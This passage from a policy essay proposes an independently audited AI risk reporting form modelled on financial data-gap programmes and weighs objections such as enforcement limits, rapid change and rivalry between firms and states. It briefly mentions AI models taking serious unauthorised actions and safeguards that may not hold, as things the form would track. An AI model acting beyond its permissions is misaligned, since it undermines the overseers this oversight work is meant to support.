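A national audit office or a group of statisticians could do the scoring, provided it took no money from AI companies. Governments and developers should not do it, since self-assessment made the finance programme's results hard to interpret. A gap would count as closed only if the scorers could reproduce a developer's reported figure from a sample of its records. They could do this confidentially, so data too sensitive to publish could still count.

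The scorers should also record whether anyone has used the data. If a home authority delayed a release or warned a hospital because of an item on the form, it would report this after a suitable interval. An item that nobody had used for two years would need a new justification to stay on the form. The finance programme never kept such a record, which is one reason its benefits are hard to assess.

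### Objections

Many governments cannot compel developers to report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. In the United States, Mehta would give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither has a mandate to require incident reports, and the center's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the post.

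One reply is that officials need no legal powers to list and sort the gaps, and a published list would show legislators which powers are missing. The EU and California can already require some of the items. A government can reach foreign companies by making reports a condition of selling in its market, and Hassabis would apply his tests to models from any country. But the objection is largely right about models that a company or an army uses only in its own country, because none of this helps with them.

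AI also has no equivalent of a balance sheet. When one bank lends to another, the loan appears in both banks' books, so officials can check one against the other. Mehta concedes that no such cross-check exists for AI capability, and that ratios and scores could give a false impression of rigour. The Royal Statistical Society told Britain's AI minister that regulation had developed faster than the methods for evaluating AI.

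Some items have a second record. A cloud company's bills can confirm how much computing a developer used, a victim may report an incident that the developer left out, and outside testers know how many hours they worked. For evaluation results, officials could adapt a rule from banking. Large banks may use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Some banks chose flattering assumptions, so under the latest rules the result cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what a standard method gives. A developer could report its results on its own tests beside those on a common set, and would have to explain any large difference. Unexplained behaviour and the durability of safeguards would still have no second record.

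AI's pace of change is a serious difficulty. The first full American reports came almost ten years after the G20 endorsed the plan to develop a bank template. An AI form that took ten years would describe models that had been out of use for nine years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that an expert commission would struggle to give a credible account of risks that change so quickly.

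Officials could cope with this by keeping the same questions and updating the tests often. "How often do models take serious unauthorised actions?" will probably remain a good question for years, while a particular hacking test may be useless within months. When a new test replaces an old one, developers could run both for one quarter, so that officials could tell whether the models had changed or only the test. The programme could also start with incidents, session counts and suppliers, for which records exist, and add the other items later. Mehta suggests a yearly review of the form and a faster procedure for emergencies. But even a small first form would take about a year to negotiate, and officials would have to make some decisions without it.

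Rivalry could prevent developers from pooling data altogether. They do not want competitors to learn how they use their best models, and competition law in the United States and the EU restricts what rivals may tell one another. Both are good reasons for developers to report to a public authority and never directly to each other. Sending figures to a regulator under a legal duty generally carries less antitrust risk than swapping them voluntarily, especially if companies get back only old or combined data. A voluntary scheme would probably need guidance from competition authorities before it began.

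Rivalry between states is harder to overcome. A government might use safety reports to learn what foreign companies can do, or to put pressure on its own companies. Mehta proposes guarding against such pressure with legal limits on how officials may use the data, penalties for breaking them, and an expiry date for the scheme unless legislators renew it. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other with figures on named companies soon. The bank hub has worked without China, but Chinese AI developers release many of their most capable models for anyone to download, so a data store without them would miss a large part of the risk. The two countries might still agree to use the same definitions and publish national totals.

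Finally, a fixed list can draw attention away from risks that nobody has thought of, because staff and officials who spend their time completing and checking eight items may stop looking for a ninth. In 2009, IMF and FSB staff noticed that officials had lacked both statistics and "soft signals", such as how careful lenders were being. The last item on the draft form is meant to capture similar signals about AI by letting developers report anything strange before there is a category for it. If three developers independently described the same odd behaviour, the store's staff could propose a new item.

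This would work only if developers filled in the item honestly, but they would have little reason to volunteer embarrassing observations that no rule clearly covers. Protecting employees who report concerns would help, as would giving model access to independent researchers who are not limited to the reporting form. Setting aside part of the programme's budget to investigate questions that are not on the list would also be sensible.
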